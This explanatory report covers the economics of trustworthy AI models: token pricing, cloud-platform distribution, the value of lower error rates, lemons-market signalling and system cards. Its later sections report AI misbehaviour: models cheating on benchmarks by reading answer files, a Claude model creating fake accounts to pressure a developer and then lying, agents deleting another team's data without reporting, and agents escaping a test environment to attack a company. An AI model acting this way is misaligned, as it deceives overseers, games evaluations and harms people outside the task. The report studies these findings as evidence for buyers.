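# Market demand for trustworthy AI models and the distribution power of cloud platforms

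## How AI models are sold to businesses

Model developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train AI models and sell their use. A business can buy from the developer directly, through a cloud platform, or as part of software it already has. Cloud platforms, chiefly those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out computing power and sell access to models on the same bill. Some developers, Anthropic most openly, also present safety as part of the product. If businesses pay more for a model because they trust it more than equally capable ones, the extra is a safety premium. How much of that premium reaches the developer depends on how the business buys the model, because a cloud platform keeps part of the payment as a distribution fee.

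A bank might want a model to read the payslips, company accounts and property valuations in its loan files and draft a memo on each file for a loan officer.

### Tokens, APIs and the bill

The bank's software sends each file to the model over an API, the connection through which a program submits requests and receives answers. The seller meters this traffic in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. Tokens that the model writes cost more than tokens that it reads. OpenAI adds up separate charges for new input, cached input and output, and Anthropic's bills follow the same pattern:

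bill = (N × n + C × c + W × w) ÷ 1,000,000

N is the number of new tokens the model reads, C the number of cached tokens it reads, and W the number of tokens it writes. n, c and w are the respective prices per million tokens.

Cached input is text that the seller has kept from a recent request, so that the model need not process it afresh.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, a top model released in November 2026, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic also estimates that a 500-kilobyte research paper is about 125,000 tokens. A bank would pay $1.00 to have the model read a loan file of that length and 8 cents more for a 2,000-token memo, perhaps three pages. Ten thousand files a month would cost $10,800. Anthropic's batch service halves the bill if the bank can wait for its answers, and a mid-range model such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, if it is good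 enough, reduces the bill to $2,700. Attaching a 25,000-token lending manual to every file costs 20 cents each time at the full rate and half a cent from the cache.

OpenAI charges the same $8 and $40 for its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so any safety premium does not appear in the list prices.

Subscription customers instead pay a fixed monthly sum for each user. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the company-research firm Sacra, a standard team seat for Claude costs $20 to $25 a month, and the self-service enterprise plan combines a $20 seat with metered use at API rates. Sacra puts metered use at $26.3 billion, or 79% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, against $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Metered use brings in more partly because a model working as an agent, opening documents and checking its own figures, makes many calls for a single task, so spending can rise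 without any new users.

Which scheme is cheaper depends on the workload. eWeek's *Google Targets AI Sticker Shock* found that metering for Google's Gemini Enterprise may cost much less when use is light or intermittent, although memory and storage can cost extra. On some platforms, a bank with heavy, steady traffic can also choose to pay a fixed fee for reserved capacity, which Google Cloud's *Anthropic's Claude models* lists as "provisioned throughput".

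### The bank's three routes

If the bank buys directly, it deals only with Anthropic, which sets the price, operates the service and sends the bill, though it rents much of the underlying computing, some of it from Google. Anthropic is also liable for faults, within narrow limits. *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, reproduces a version of Anthropic's commercial terms that covers both Anthropic's own API keys and sales through Amazon. Under those terms, Anthropic supplies its outputs "as is", and the customer must judge whether they suit its purpose. Anthropic excludes liability for lost profits and caps most other liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. For the bank in the example, the cap is $129,600, which could easily be less than the loss on one bad commercial loan.

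The second route is to buy through a cloud platform. Large companies often promise in advance to spend a certain sum on the platform, usually for a discount, and model purchases can count towards this committed spend. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling models. Anthropic is the legal seller, and its terms govern the use of Claude. AWS runs the computers, invoices the customer, and collects both an infrastructure fee and a share of the revenue.

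Amazon also sells Claude in a second form, and the difference would matter to the bank's compliance staff. On Bedrock, AWS operates the model and is the only company that processes the bank's data. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the model and AWS handles log-in and billing. AWS warns that its security certifications and audit reports do not cover the Anthropic-run version and tells customers to do their own checks. Google Cloud likewise offers a Google-managed and an Anthropic-managed Claude. Microsoft's service, Foundry, has only an Anthropic-run version. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the model whether it runs on Microsoft's machines or elsewhere, and the charge appears on the bill for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. With any of these three clouds, the bank cannot tell from its invoice which company handles its files.

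Responsibility for faults is divided in the same way. Anthropic's *I use Claude in Amazon Bedrock* directs Bedrock customers to AWS for support, and an archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* disclaims responsibility for the cloud platforms that host its models. Anthropic's contract therefore governs complaints about the model's output, such as a badly reasoned memo, while Amazon's governs outages on its platform.

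Buying through a platform doesn't have to cost the bank more. AWS charges the same for Claude Platform as Anthropic does directly, and Amazon (2026) says its prices for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also match OpenAI's own. Where prices match, the distribution fee comes out of what the developer receives. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) cites a Reuters calculation that this fee was about 16 cents of each dollar sold through Amazon and Google in 2025.

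On the third route, the bank may hardly notice that it is buying a model. The firm that supplies its document system or office suite adds an AI feature, picks the model, pays for the tokens and includes the cost in its own price. The bank's contract is with this software firm. Anthropic's promise to defend customers against copyright claims covers its direct customer, here the software firm, and that customer's staff, so the bank has only whatever protection the software firm agrees to give. It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for what. Anthropic handles some data inside Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and Redress Compliance's *Why Microsoft's AI Terms Deserve Scrutiny in 2026* advises legal teams to make Microsoft confirm exactly what that role covers and on what legal basis European data reaches Anthropic. Redress Compliance is a consultancy with a commercial interest in such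 worries, but a bank's regulator might well ask the same questions.

| Route | Who sets the price | Who runs the model | Who sends the bill | Who answers for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, partly on rented computers | Anthropic | Anthropic, up to its liability cap |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic for the model, Amazon for hosting and support |
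| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft | Anthropic under its terms; Microsoft takes support requests |
| Inside other software | The software firm | Whichever supplier the software firm picks | The software firm | The software firm, under its own contract |

### Five things sold as trust

Sellers use "trustworthy" for at least five separate qualities, or trust attributes, and a model can have some without the others.

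The bank probably cares most about predictable behaviour. If a payslip is missing from a loan file, a predictable model reports the gap every time and does not invent an income. Predictability also has the weakest contractual backing. Anthropic's terms require customers to accept that factual statements in outputs may be false or misleading, and Sacra notes a warning in the company's prospectus that models may act in unintended ways, including by concealing information.

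Security means keeping intruders and the supplier's own staff away from the bank's data and the machines that process it. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* states that Anthropic personnel have no access to the infrastructure on which Bedrock runs Claude.

Data handling concerns what customer data the supplier may keep, where it may process that data and what else it may do with it. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training models on customers' content. Location can be harder to settle. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner on Reddit who says a client, "a big Dutch bank", forbids the use of Claude through Foundry because of how Anthropic processes the data. That is a single anonymous post, but Foundry does offer Claude only with worldwide or US-only processing and has no European zone. Restricting where data is processed can also cost more. Anthropic adds 10% to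 its token rates for US-only processing, and OpenAI adds 10% for regional processing on its recent models.

Legal protection is a promise to defend the customer in court. If Anthropic's model copies a passage from a copyrighted report into a bank's loan memo and the copyright owner sues the bank, Anthropic promises to defend the bank and pay any judgment, and its liability cap does not apply. The promise does not cover claims arising from material that the bank itself supplied. Terms vary by developer. Mistral, a French company, makes a similar copyright promise on Bedrock but limits its other liability to four months of payments or €10,000, whichever is lower.

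Prevention of wider harm is a developer's effort to stop its models from helping people injure others. Amazon sells GPT-5.6 Cyber, an OpenAI model trained for cybersecurity work, only to eligible customers. Anthropic similarly restricts its Mythos models to trusted programmes. Sacra explains that Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which is sold openly, but different safeguards.

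The first four attributes mainly protect the buyer, although a borrower also gains when the bank's model reads a file correctly, while wider-harm prevention mainly protects people outside the sale. The bank had no plans to write malicious software, so a safeguard against it has little direct value to the bank and may even have drawbacks. For certain models, Anthropic reserves the right to retain and review customers' inputs and outputs for safety, including those of customers on cloud platforms, and this overrides any earlier promise to keep no data. A bank that chose its supplier for strict data handling could leave over this.

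### The developers and platforms in late 2026

Anthropic sells Claude mainly to businesses. OpenAI develops the GPT models and runs ChatGPT, which has the largest direct consumer audience in AI, with more than a billion weekly users. Google develops Gemini and builds it into its search engine, office software and phones. Other developers publish their models' trained parameters so that any firm can run them. They include Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China, Alibaba with Qwen, and Meta with Llama. AWS sells Llama and Qwen through its Bedrock service and passes on the developers' licences to customers.

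Trust in an open-weight model can depend on the company that runs it as well as the one that developed it. Fireworks, an American company that runs other firms' models, offers Moonshot's Kimi K3 with US-only processing and zero data retention, according to Sacra. A bank can therefore get strict data handling regardless of who trained the model.

Amazon and Microsoft each sell Claude and OpenAI's models, while Google sells Claude and its own Gemini. In May 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues noted that no cloud offered all three of these leading closed model families. Amazon had only recently gained access to OpenAI's top models. InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) explains that this followed a revision of OpenAI's exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft.

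All three platforms train their own models, so they have a stake in which models their customers choose. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, supply its computing and collect payments from its customers. Sales through the two platforms made up 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, 龙 reports from a confidential filing that Reuters obtained.

### Who counts as a safety-oriented developer

Here, a safety-oriented developer means one that presents safety as central to its product and makes some sacrifices for it. The term describes how a company positions itself, not how safe its models are. Anthropic makes the fullest claim to the label. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct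 and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the board. A separate company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

The claim is disputable because these arrangements govern the company, while a buyer needs to know about the model. A duty to balance interests leaves directors wide discretion, and it gives the bank no measure of how often Claude misreads a balance sheet. Anthropic also profits from the reputation, and others use it in marketing. In an interview that SiliconANGLE (2026) published as a paid media partner of Google's cloud conference, a speaker promoted Google Cloud and Anthropic as a partnership that customers could trust to build safety into models and infrastructure. The word "trust"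 is used even more broadly in consumer advertising, where Anthropic has set itself apart from OpenAI by pledging to keep Claude free of advertisements. That promise has little bearing on whether a model behaves predictably. Rivals can also cite their own safeguards, such as OpenAI's restrictions on its cybersecurity models.

A developer can sincerely label its model trustworthy and still earn nothing from the label. Its gain depends on how much of any extra amount customers pay for safety is left after the platform takes its fee and the developer covers its costs.

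## What a more trustworthy model is worth to a buyer

A business would rationally pay extra for a more trustworthy model only up to the amount the model saves it. The savings come from fewer costly mistakes and less staff time spent looking for them.

### The break-even price

Suppose a business is choosing between a standard model and a safer one that is equally capable but makes fewer harmful errors. With either model, its yearly cost is:

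yearly cost = M + e × L × T + H

M is the bill for the model. e is the probability that a task ends in a harmful error, counting only errors that get past the business's own checks. L is what one such error costs the business, T is the number of tasks a year, and H is the yearly cost of having people check the output. If 1 marks the standard model and 2 the safer one, the safer model is worth buying as long as:

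M₂ − M₁ ≤ (e₁ − e₂) × L × T + (H₁ − H₂)

The left side is the extra price. The right side is the loss avoided plus the human checking saved.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) compares models using a similar sum: the price of an answer plus the costs of waiting for it, of a mistake and of getting no answer. The last cost matters here because a cautious model may decline legitimate requests, and each refusal lowers what the buyer will pay.

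In an invented example, a business runs 1,000,000 tasks a year at $0.05 each, so its bill is $50,000. The standard model makes a harmful error in 0.5% of tasks and the safer one in 0.3%, which means 2,000 fewer errors a year. Checking costs are the same for both. The table shows the highest extra price worth paying for the safer model at different costs per error. The $1 row uses Zellinger and Thomson's rough figure for an error in a shop's search engine. The $100 row uses their rough figure for an error in a hospital's medical notes, which they think probably costs more than that.

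| Cost of one harmful error | Value of 2,000 fewer errors | Highest premium on a $50,000 bill |
|---|---|---|
| $1 (shop search) | $2,000 | 4% |
| $2 | $4,000 | 8% |
| $40 | $80,000 | 160% |
| $100 (hospital notes) | $200,000 | 400% |

The models and their error rates are the same in every row, so the premium depends only on the stakes. Demand therefore varies more by use than by company. A bank might pay much more for a reliable model to handle its loan files, but nothing extra for one to draft its staff newsletter. The percentages also depend on token prices. If the price of both models halved, the saving would still be $80,000, but it would equal 320% of the bill.

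*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on tasks like those people do for pay in online experiments. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.5% right at just under $0.25 a task, while the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite got 78% right at $0.03. The better models cost up to 22 cents more per task and made 4.5 fewer errors per 100 tasks, so they are worth the extra price to a buyer who loses more than about $4.90 per error.

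However, that comparison is between a stronger and a weaker model, so the extra 22 cents is not a premium for safety. Zellinger and Thomson advise businesses that automate meaningful work to use the most powerful model available, since mistakes are likely to cost far more than tokens. Much of the money buyers spend to avoid errors may therefore go to the developer with the most capable model, whether or not that developer presents itself as focused on safety.

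Other trust attributes fit the same formula. A copyright promise lowers L for one kind of loss, and better security lowers the probability of another. A business that a single error could ruin might pay more than the formula suggests, as people do for insurance. All buyers need rough estimates of e₁ and e₂, which are hard to observe.

### How cheap and reliable models share a market

The break-even price is a ceiling, and a buyer can often pay less if sellers compete. Economists call products vertically differentiated when everyone agrees which is better but buyers value the improvement differently. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) presents the classic model, in which buyers differ in income. Buyers of AI models can differ in how much an error costs them.

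If a more reliable model costs 2 cents more per task than a cheaper one and its error rate is 0.2 percentage points lower, it saves money for any buyer whose errors cost more than $10 each. Those buyers choose it, and the rest choose the cheaper model.

Shaked and Sutton's firms first decide whether to enter the market, then choose a quality, then set a price. When two firms enter, they choose different qualities, because similar products would force them to compete harder on price. Both make a profit. A survey by Mañez and Waterson (2001), *Multiproduct Firms and Product Differentiation*, sets out a version in which buyers weigh quality against price just as the break-even formula does. If buyers' costs per error are spread evenly between a low figure a and a high figure b, and b is between two and four times a, the sellers' margins per task are:

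reliable model's margin = g × (2b − a) ÷ 3

cheap model's margin = g × (b − 2a) ÷ 3

g is the gap between the two error rates, and the margins are what each seller earns above its production cost, which the model takes to be the same for both. Suppose errors cost buyers between $10 and $30 and the gap is 0.2 percentage points. The reliable seller earns 3.3 cents a task and the cheap one 0.7 cents. If the cheap seller closes half the gap, both margins halve. If it closes the whole gap, buyers choose on price alone and both margins disappear. The cheap seller therefore has a reason not to catch up completely.

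A third seller removes that restraint. Shaked and Sutton show that when three or more firms enter, they all offer the highest possible quality and none makes a profit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are already three sellers, and the developers of open-weight models add more.

The prediction is probably too pessimistic for AI, because it assumes that the buyer with the most at stake cares at most four times as much about quality as the buyer with the least. A buyer using AI for hospital notes cares about a hundred times as much as one using it for shop search. Shaked and Sutton say that more products can survive when buyers vary more, but they could not show that firms would then choose different levels of quality.

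Products can also differ in ways that buyers rank differently, such as writing style or skill at a particular kind of code. Mañez and Waterson report that when products differ enough in this way, a firm can close a quality gap and still raise its price. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found signs of such differences. Users seemed to treat Anthropic's Sonnet models as substitutes for one another but not for other models. A developer can earn a good margin from such differences, but counting that margin as a safety premium would be a mistake.

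Rivals are also likely to catch up on some tasks before others. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that when two models give similar answers of similar length to a task, a rational user picks the cheaper one. Some platforms already route requests in a way that makes suppliers compete on price. A premium would then last longest on difficult, high-stakes work where error rates still differ.

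### Checking the work instead

A business could instead buy the cheaper model and check its output for errors. How well this works depends on how much each check costs and how many errors it finds.

In the $40 example, the standard model's errors cost an average of 20 cents a task. That would buy 12 seconds of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour, so it isn't worth paying someone to review every task.

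For the bank's loan files, by contrast, suppose a bad memo costs $5,000 and a loan officer, at the same wage, spends six minutes on each file and catches four in five errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, review costs $6 a file and avoids $20 of expected loss, so the bank reviews every file. Switching to a model with a 0.3% error rate would save $10 a file without review, but only $2 with it. That is still nearly twice the bank's $1.08 model bill for the file, but review has removed 80% of the safer model's value.

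With these figures, the bank would stop reviewing once a model's error rate fell to 0.15%. Each further cut of 0.1 percentage points would then be worth $5 a file, compared with $1 while the officers were still checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds that wherever checking is costly, a small change in a model's ability can move a user abruptly from checked to unchecked use. Two banks with similar loan books might therefore put very different values on the same improvement.

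Automatic filters are cheaper than people. Suppose a filter costs the business in the $40 example $30,000 a year and catches 40% of either model's errors. The standard model would then cause 3,000 harmful errors and the safer one 1,800. The maximum extra amount the business would pay for the safer model falls from $80,000 to $48,000. It would fall further, to $30,000, if the filter caught exactly the errors that the safer model avoids, because the business would then need only the filter or the safer model, not both.

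Experiments suggest that home-made safeguards help less than this. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger and Liu, 2025) studied cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes difficult questions to a larger one. Letting the small model decline some questions outright cut costs by 13% and errors by 5% on average across six benchmarks. But the system declined 4.1% more often, and a business needs someone to handle those cases. The small and large models also tended to fail on the same questions, which limits how well one model can check another.

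Zellinger and Thomson compared cascades with a large model working alone on difficult mathematics questions. The large model was usually the better choice once a mistake cost as little as 10 cents. But a cascade that began with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat the large model for mistakes costing up to $10,000, even though Llama did comparatively poorly by itself. A cascade's success depended on how well the first model's confidence predicted its errors. A buyer who can tell when the first model is likely to be wrong may therefore not need the more reliable model for every question.

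Human checking may become a weaker substitute for a trustworthy model as AI takes on longer tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that reviewers struggle to spot errors reliably in long chains of reasoning. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a widening gap, in which computing makes work cheaper to automate while scarce expertise and slow feedback make it more expensive to verify. If that is right, savings on human checking will account for more of a trustworthy model's value, but buyers will also find it harder to confirm that a model is trustworthy.

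### Harm that falls on other people

L includes only what an error costs the buyer. If a model misreads a payslip and the bank turns down a sound borrower, the bank loses the profit on one loan, but the borrower may lose a house.

Zellinger and Thomson's estimate for medical diagnosis shows how large the difference can be. They use an average malpractice payout of $500,000 and estimate the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit. Their inputs imply about one lawsuit for every 1,500 errors, or $333 per error, although they also give a rounder figure of $1,000. The doctor pays nothing in court for the other 1,499 errors, regardless of how much they harm patients.

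The cost of an error to the buyer can be split as follows:

L = B + k × D

B is the buyer's own loss, D is the harm to others, and k is the share of that harm that comes back to the buyer through compensation, fines or lost customers. Suppose an error costs the buyer $2 and other people $200. Avoiding 2,000 errors is then worth $4,000 to the buyer if k is zero, and $44,000 if k is a tenth. The total value to the buyer and everyone else is $404,000 in both cases.

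k is close to zero for the prevention of wider harm, because each buyer gets very little of the benefit. A bank that refused to pay for safeguards against the model's use in writing malicious software would barely change its own risk of attack. A developer that spends heavily on such safeguards therefore cannot expect ordinary buyers to cover the cost out of self-interest.

### How law and regulation move the harm

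Lawsuits raise k most directly. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, probably from a small starting number. The piece also notes that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in coverage.

Buyers also cannot recover much of the loss from the developer. At $40 each, the standard model's 5,000 errors would cost the business in the example $200,000, but Anthropic's liability cap would limit most claims to $50,000. Buyers therefore still have a reason to pay for a model that makes fewer errors.

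US bank regulators have so far added less pressure than one might expect. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from faulty or misused quantitative models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance does not cover generative AI or agents, because they are new and changing quickly, and that supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the guidance is likely to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

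On November 4, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a separate framework for its examiners. The framework covers ordinary AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence" following an executive order. In it, the OCC (2026) says that a bank's controls "could increase" with the consequences of a failure, and that high-consequence uses may need more human oversight and independent validation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

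The umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, has also published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reported in September in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people who describe regulators stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. A bank that expects examiners to ask difficult questions may well pay for a model with better documentation. But it would be acting on a guess about supervision, since no AI-specific rule in these documents requires it to buy one.

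The European Union's AI Act goes further, but its main duties for high-risk uses have not taken effect. Annex III of the Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the Act would probably cover the bank's consumer loans. Firms that use such systems, which the Act calls deployers, must assign competent people to oversee them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* also points to deployers' duties to monitor systems and report serious incidents (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026).

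These duties were due in August 2026. The EU postponed them in mid-2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline now lists December 2, 2027 for the Annex III uses. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products follow on August 2, 2028. Banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), but the duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot kept its August 2026 date.

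Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a firm that repurposes a bought system for a high-risk use takes on the obligations of a provider, the Act's term for the company that supplies the system. A bank that adapts a general-purpose model to judge loan applicants could therefore face a provider's obligations as well as a deployer's. It would then have a strong reason to prefer a developer that could supply the technical evidence it needed.

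Regulation can also reduce the value of a safer model. The OCC's framework suggests classifying uses by their consequences, the AI's authority and the degree of human oversight, and the EU's high-risk list also depends on the use. If a bank must have a person review every loan decision even when the model rarely errs, a better model doesn't save any review time, and the reviewer will catch some of the errors that the bank would otherwise pay the developer to prevent.

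## How buyers can tell which models are trustworthy

A buyer can work out a break-even price only if it knows how often each model errs, and finding out is expensive. A business would have to check about 15,600 outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 0.3% and 0.5%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At a minute per output and $60 an hour, that would cost about $31,000. The business whose errors cost $40 each would save $80,000 a year with the safer model, so checking would cost more than a third of the first year's savings. A new version of either model could make the results outdated within months.

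Most buyers therefore rely on what other people tell them about a model, starting with the company that sells it.

### A market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one.

The same business would pay 5 cents a task for the standard model and up to 13 cents for the safer one, because 2,000 fewer errors in a million tasks save it 8 cents a task. Suppose the standard model costs its developer 4 cents a task and the safer one costs 10 cents, including the safety work. If buyers can tell the two apart, the safer model can sell for 13 cents and earn its developer 3 cents a task. If they cannot, they will pay no more than the average value of the models on offer:

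highest price = s × 13 cents + (1 − s) × 5 cents

s is the share of models on the market that are the safer kind.

| Share of safer models | Highest price per task | Safer developer's margin | Standard developer's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 cents | 3 cents | none on sale |
| 75% | 11 cents | 1 cent | 7 cents |
| 50% | 9 cents | loss of 1 cent | 5 cents |
| 0% | 5 cents | none on sale | 1 cent |

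When half the models are safer, the developers of the safer models lose money on every task, so they leave the market or stop paying for safety. Buyers then find only standard models and pay 5 cents. Each task produces 1 cent of value above its cost, instead of the 3 cents a safer model would have produced. In this example, the safer developers bear the loss, because they would have earned 3 cents a task if buyers had been able to tell the models apart. Standard developers would have earned the same 1 cent, and buyers would still have paid the full value of what they got.

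When there are many levels of quality, the sellers with the best products leave the market first. Average quality and the price then fall, which drives out the next best sellers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply this argument to safety spending. They say a firm that pays for safety teams, ethics boards and simulated attacks on its own models cannot charge more for those models, because buyers discount every seller's claims equally.

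Unlike anonymous used-car dealers, AI developers sell to the same customers every month and lose business when a fault is discovered. They therefore have a reason to fix faults that customers notice in daily use, but less reason to fix errors that are rare or take years to appear, such as a badly judged loan that eventually defaults.

### What a signal needs

A safer developer can escape the average price if it can do something that a less safe developer would not find worth copying. Michael Spence, another economist, worked out the condition in the 1970s for job applicants with degrees. For AI developers it reads:

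cost to the safer developer < extra revenue from the signal < cost to the less safe developer

In the example, the extra revenue is $80,000 a year from one customer. A badge that costs every developer $20,000 wouldn't help the buyer tell the two developers apart, because both would buy it. A test would distinguish them if it cost the safer developer $20,000 and the standard developer, which would first have to repair its model, $150,000. If the repair cost only $60,000, the standard developer would pay for it and pass. That would be fine for the buyer if the repair were real, but the developer might have spent the money training its model for the test.

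### An experiment with AI lemons

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) examines how people choose when some AI systems are lemons, meaning low-quality systems. The researchers recruited 330 people online and gave each one 30 decisions: ten images of skin that might show cancer, ten loan applications and ten hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned about 10 cents. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time, based on earlier studies.

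The researchers made three, six or nine of the ten systems lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which exposed two-thirds of the lemons but was just as high for the rest as for the good systems. A final group of 30 people, who faced nine lemons, also saw a data-quality rating that exposed all nine.

A high accuracy score was therefore weaker evidence of a good system when the market had more lemons. The chance that a high-scoring system was good fell from 88% with three lemons to 67% with six and 25% with nine. With six lemons, a participant would earn an average of 13.5 coins per decision by picking a system at random, 16.5 by answering alone and 19.5 by picking a high-scoring system. A rational participant should therefore have used the AI in that market only when the scores were visible.

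Participants instead handed over 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine, and seeing the scores made no significant difference to how often they did so. The scores did help them choose better systems. With three lemons, participants who saw scores earned 36 more coins over ten decisions than those who saw only names, and with six they earned 24 more. With nine, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. Full disclosure in the nine-lemon market added 91 coins, or about three more correct answers in ten.

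Even with full disclosure, participants delegated only 58% of their decisions, although they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. They gave up around a fifth of what they could have earned. This may be the most worrying result for a safety-oriented developer, because it suggests that some buyers will not act on proof of quality even when it is perfect.

The experiment supports only part of the lemons argument. It used a fixed price, so it could not show prices collapsing or good sellers leaving. The participants were laypeople playing for 10 cents an answer, while a bank has procurement staff, trial periods and a contract. The ten systems changed after every decision, so none could build a reputation. In other ways, the participants' task was easier than a bank's. They learned at once whether each answer was right, and the lemons were far worse than the good systems,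 while two leading models may differ by a fraction of a percentage point.

### System cards

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. The developers pay for the work, choose the tests and write up the results. Buyers can learn a lot from the card if the developer is honest, but nobody outside the company has to confirm it.

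A developer can mislead buyers without stating anything false. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 described Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, as "saturated" and reported a pass rate near 100%. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) points out that Anthropic had not checked whether the model cheated. He ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every attempt. In 37.1% of the passes, the model had cheated, for example by finding a published solution online or reading the answer from a file in the testing system. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. These results do not prove that Opus 4.6's score was inflated, but readers of the system card could not tell whether it was.

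Developers also have a reason to publish little. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a detailed model card gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to the model's weaknesses. In theory, good sellers reveal their results and buyers assume the worst of those that stay silent, but this assumes that buyers can verify quality and that disclosure doesn't harm the seller. When it does, a safer developer can lose more by being candid than a less safe one loses by being vague, which makes disclosure an unreliable signal of safety.

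A developer's stated rules for its model are even weaker evidence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, says Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". Semafor reported that in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos wrote malicious code, created fake accounts to press a human developer to accept it, and then lied by calling it an innocent mistake. The testers had asked for offensive hacking, so the model was partly following instructions, but the deception still broke Anthropic's rule.

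### Outside tests

The security start-up Gray Swan launched the most detailed public comparison of cheating rates on December 1, 2026, as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, behavior that researchers call reward hacking. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models this way.

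Gray Swan tests agents in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated work environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A bank might worry that an agent would take a similar shortcut, such as marking a loan file complete without opening the valuation.

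| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Reputation and recent news would both have misled buyers. Anthropic has built its name on safety more than any rival, yet OpenAI's best model cheated less. Faisal recalls that in July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. Four months later, OpenAI released the model with the lowest cheating rate in the table.

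Buyers who rely on a developer's brand can also miss large differences between its models. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A bank that approves a supplier once and then accepts any model it offers has learned little about the models it will use.

The lead over Anthropic is less certain than it looks in the table. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the top few models could change if Gray Swan ran the test again. The gap between those models and Grok 4.7 is too large for any plausible margin of error to explain.

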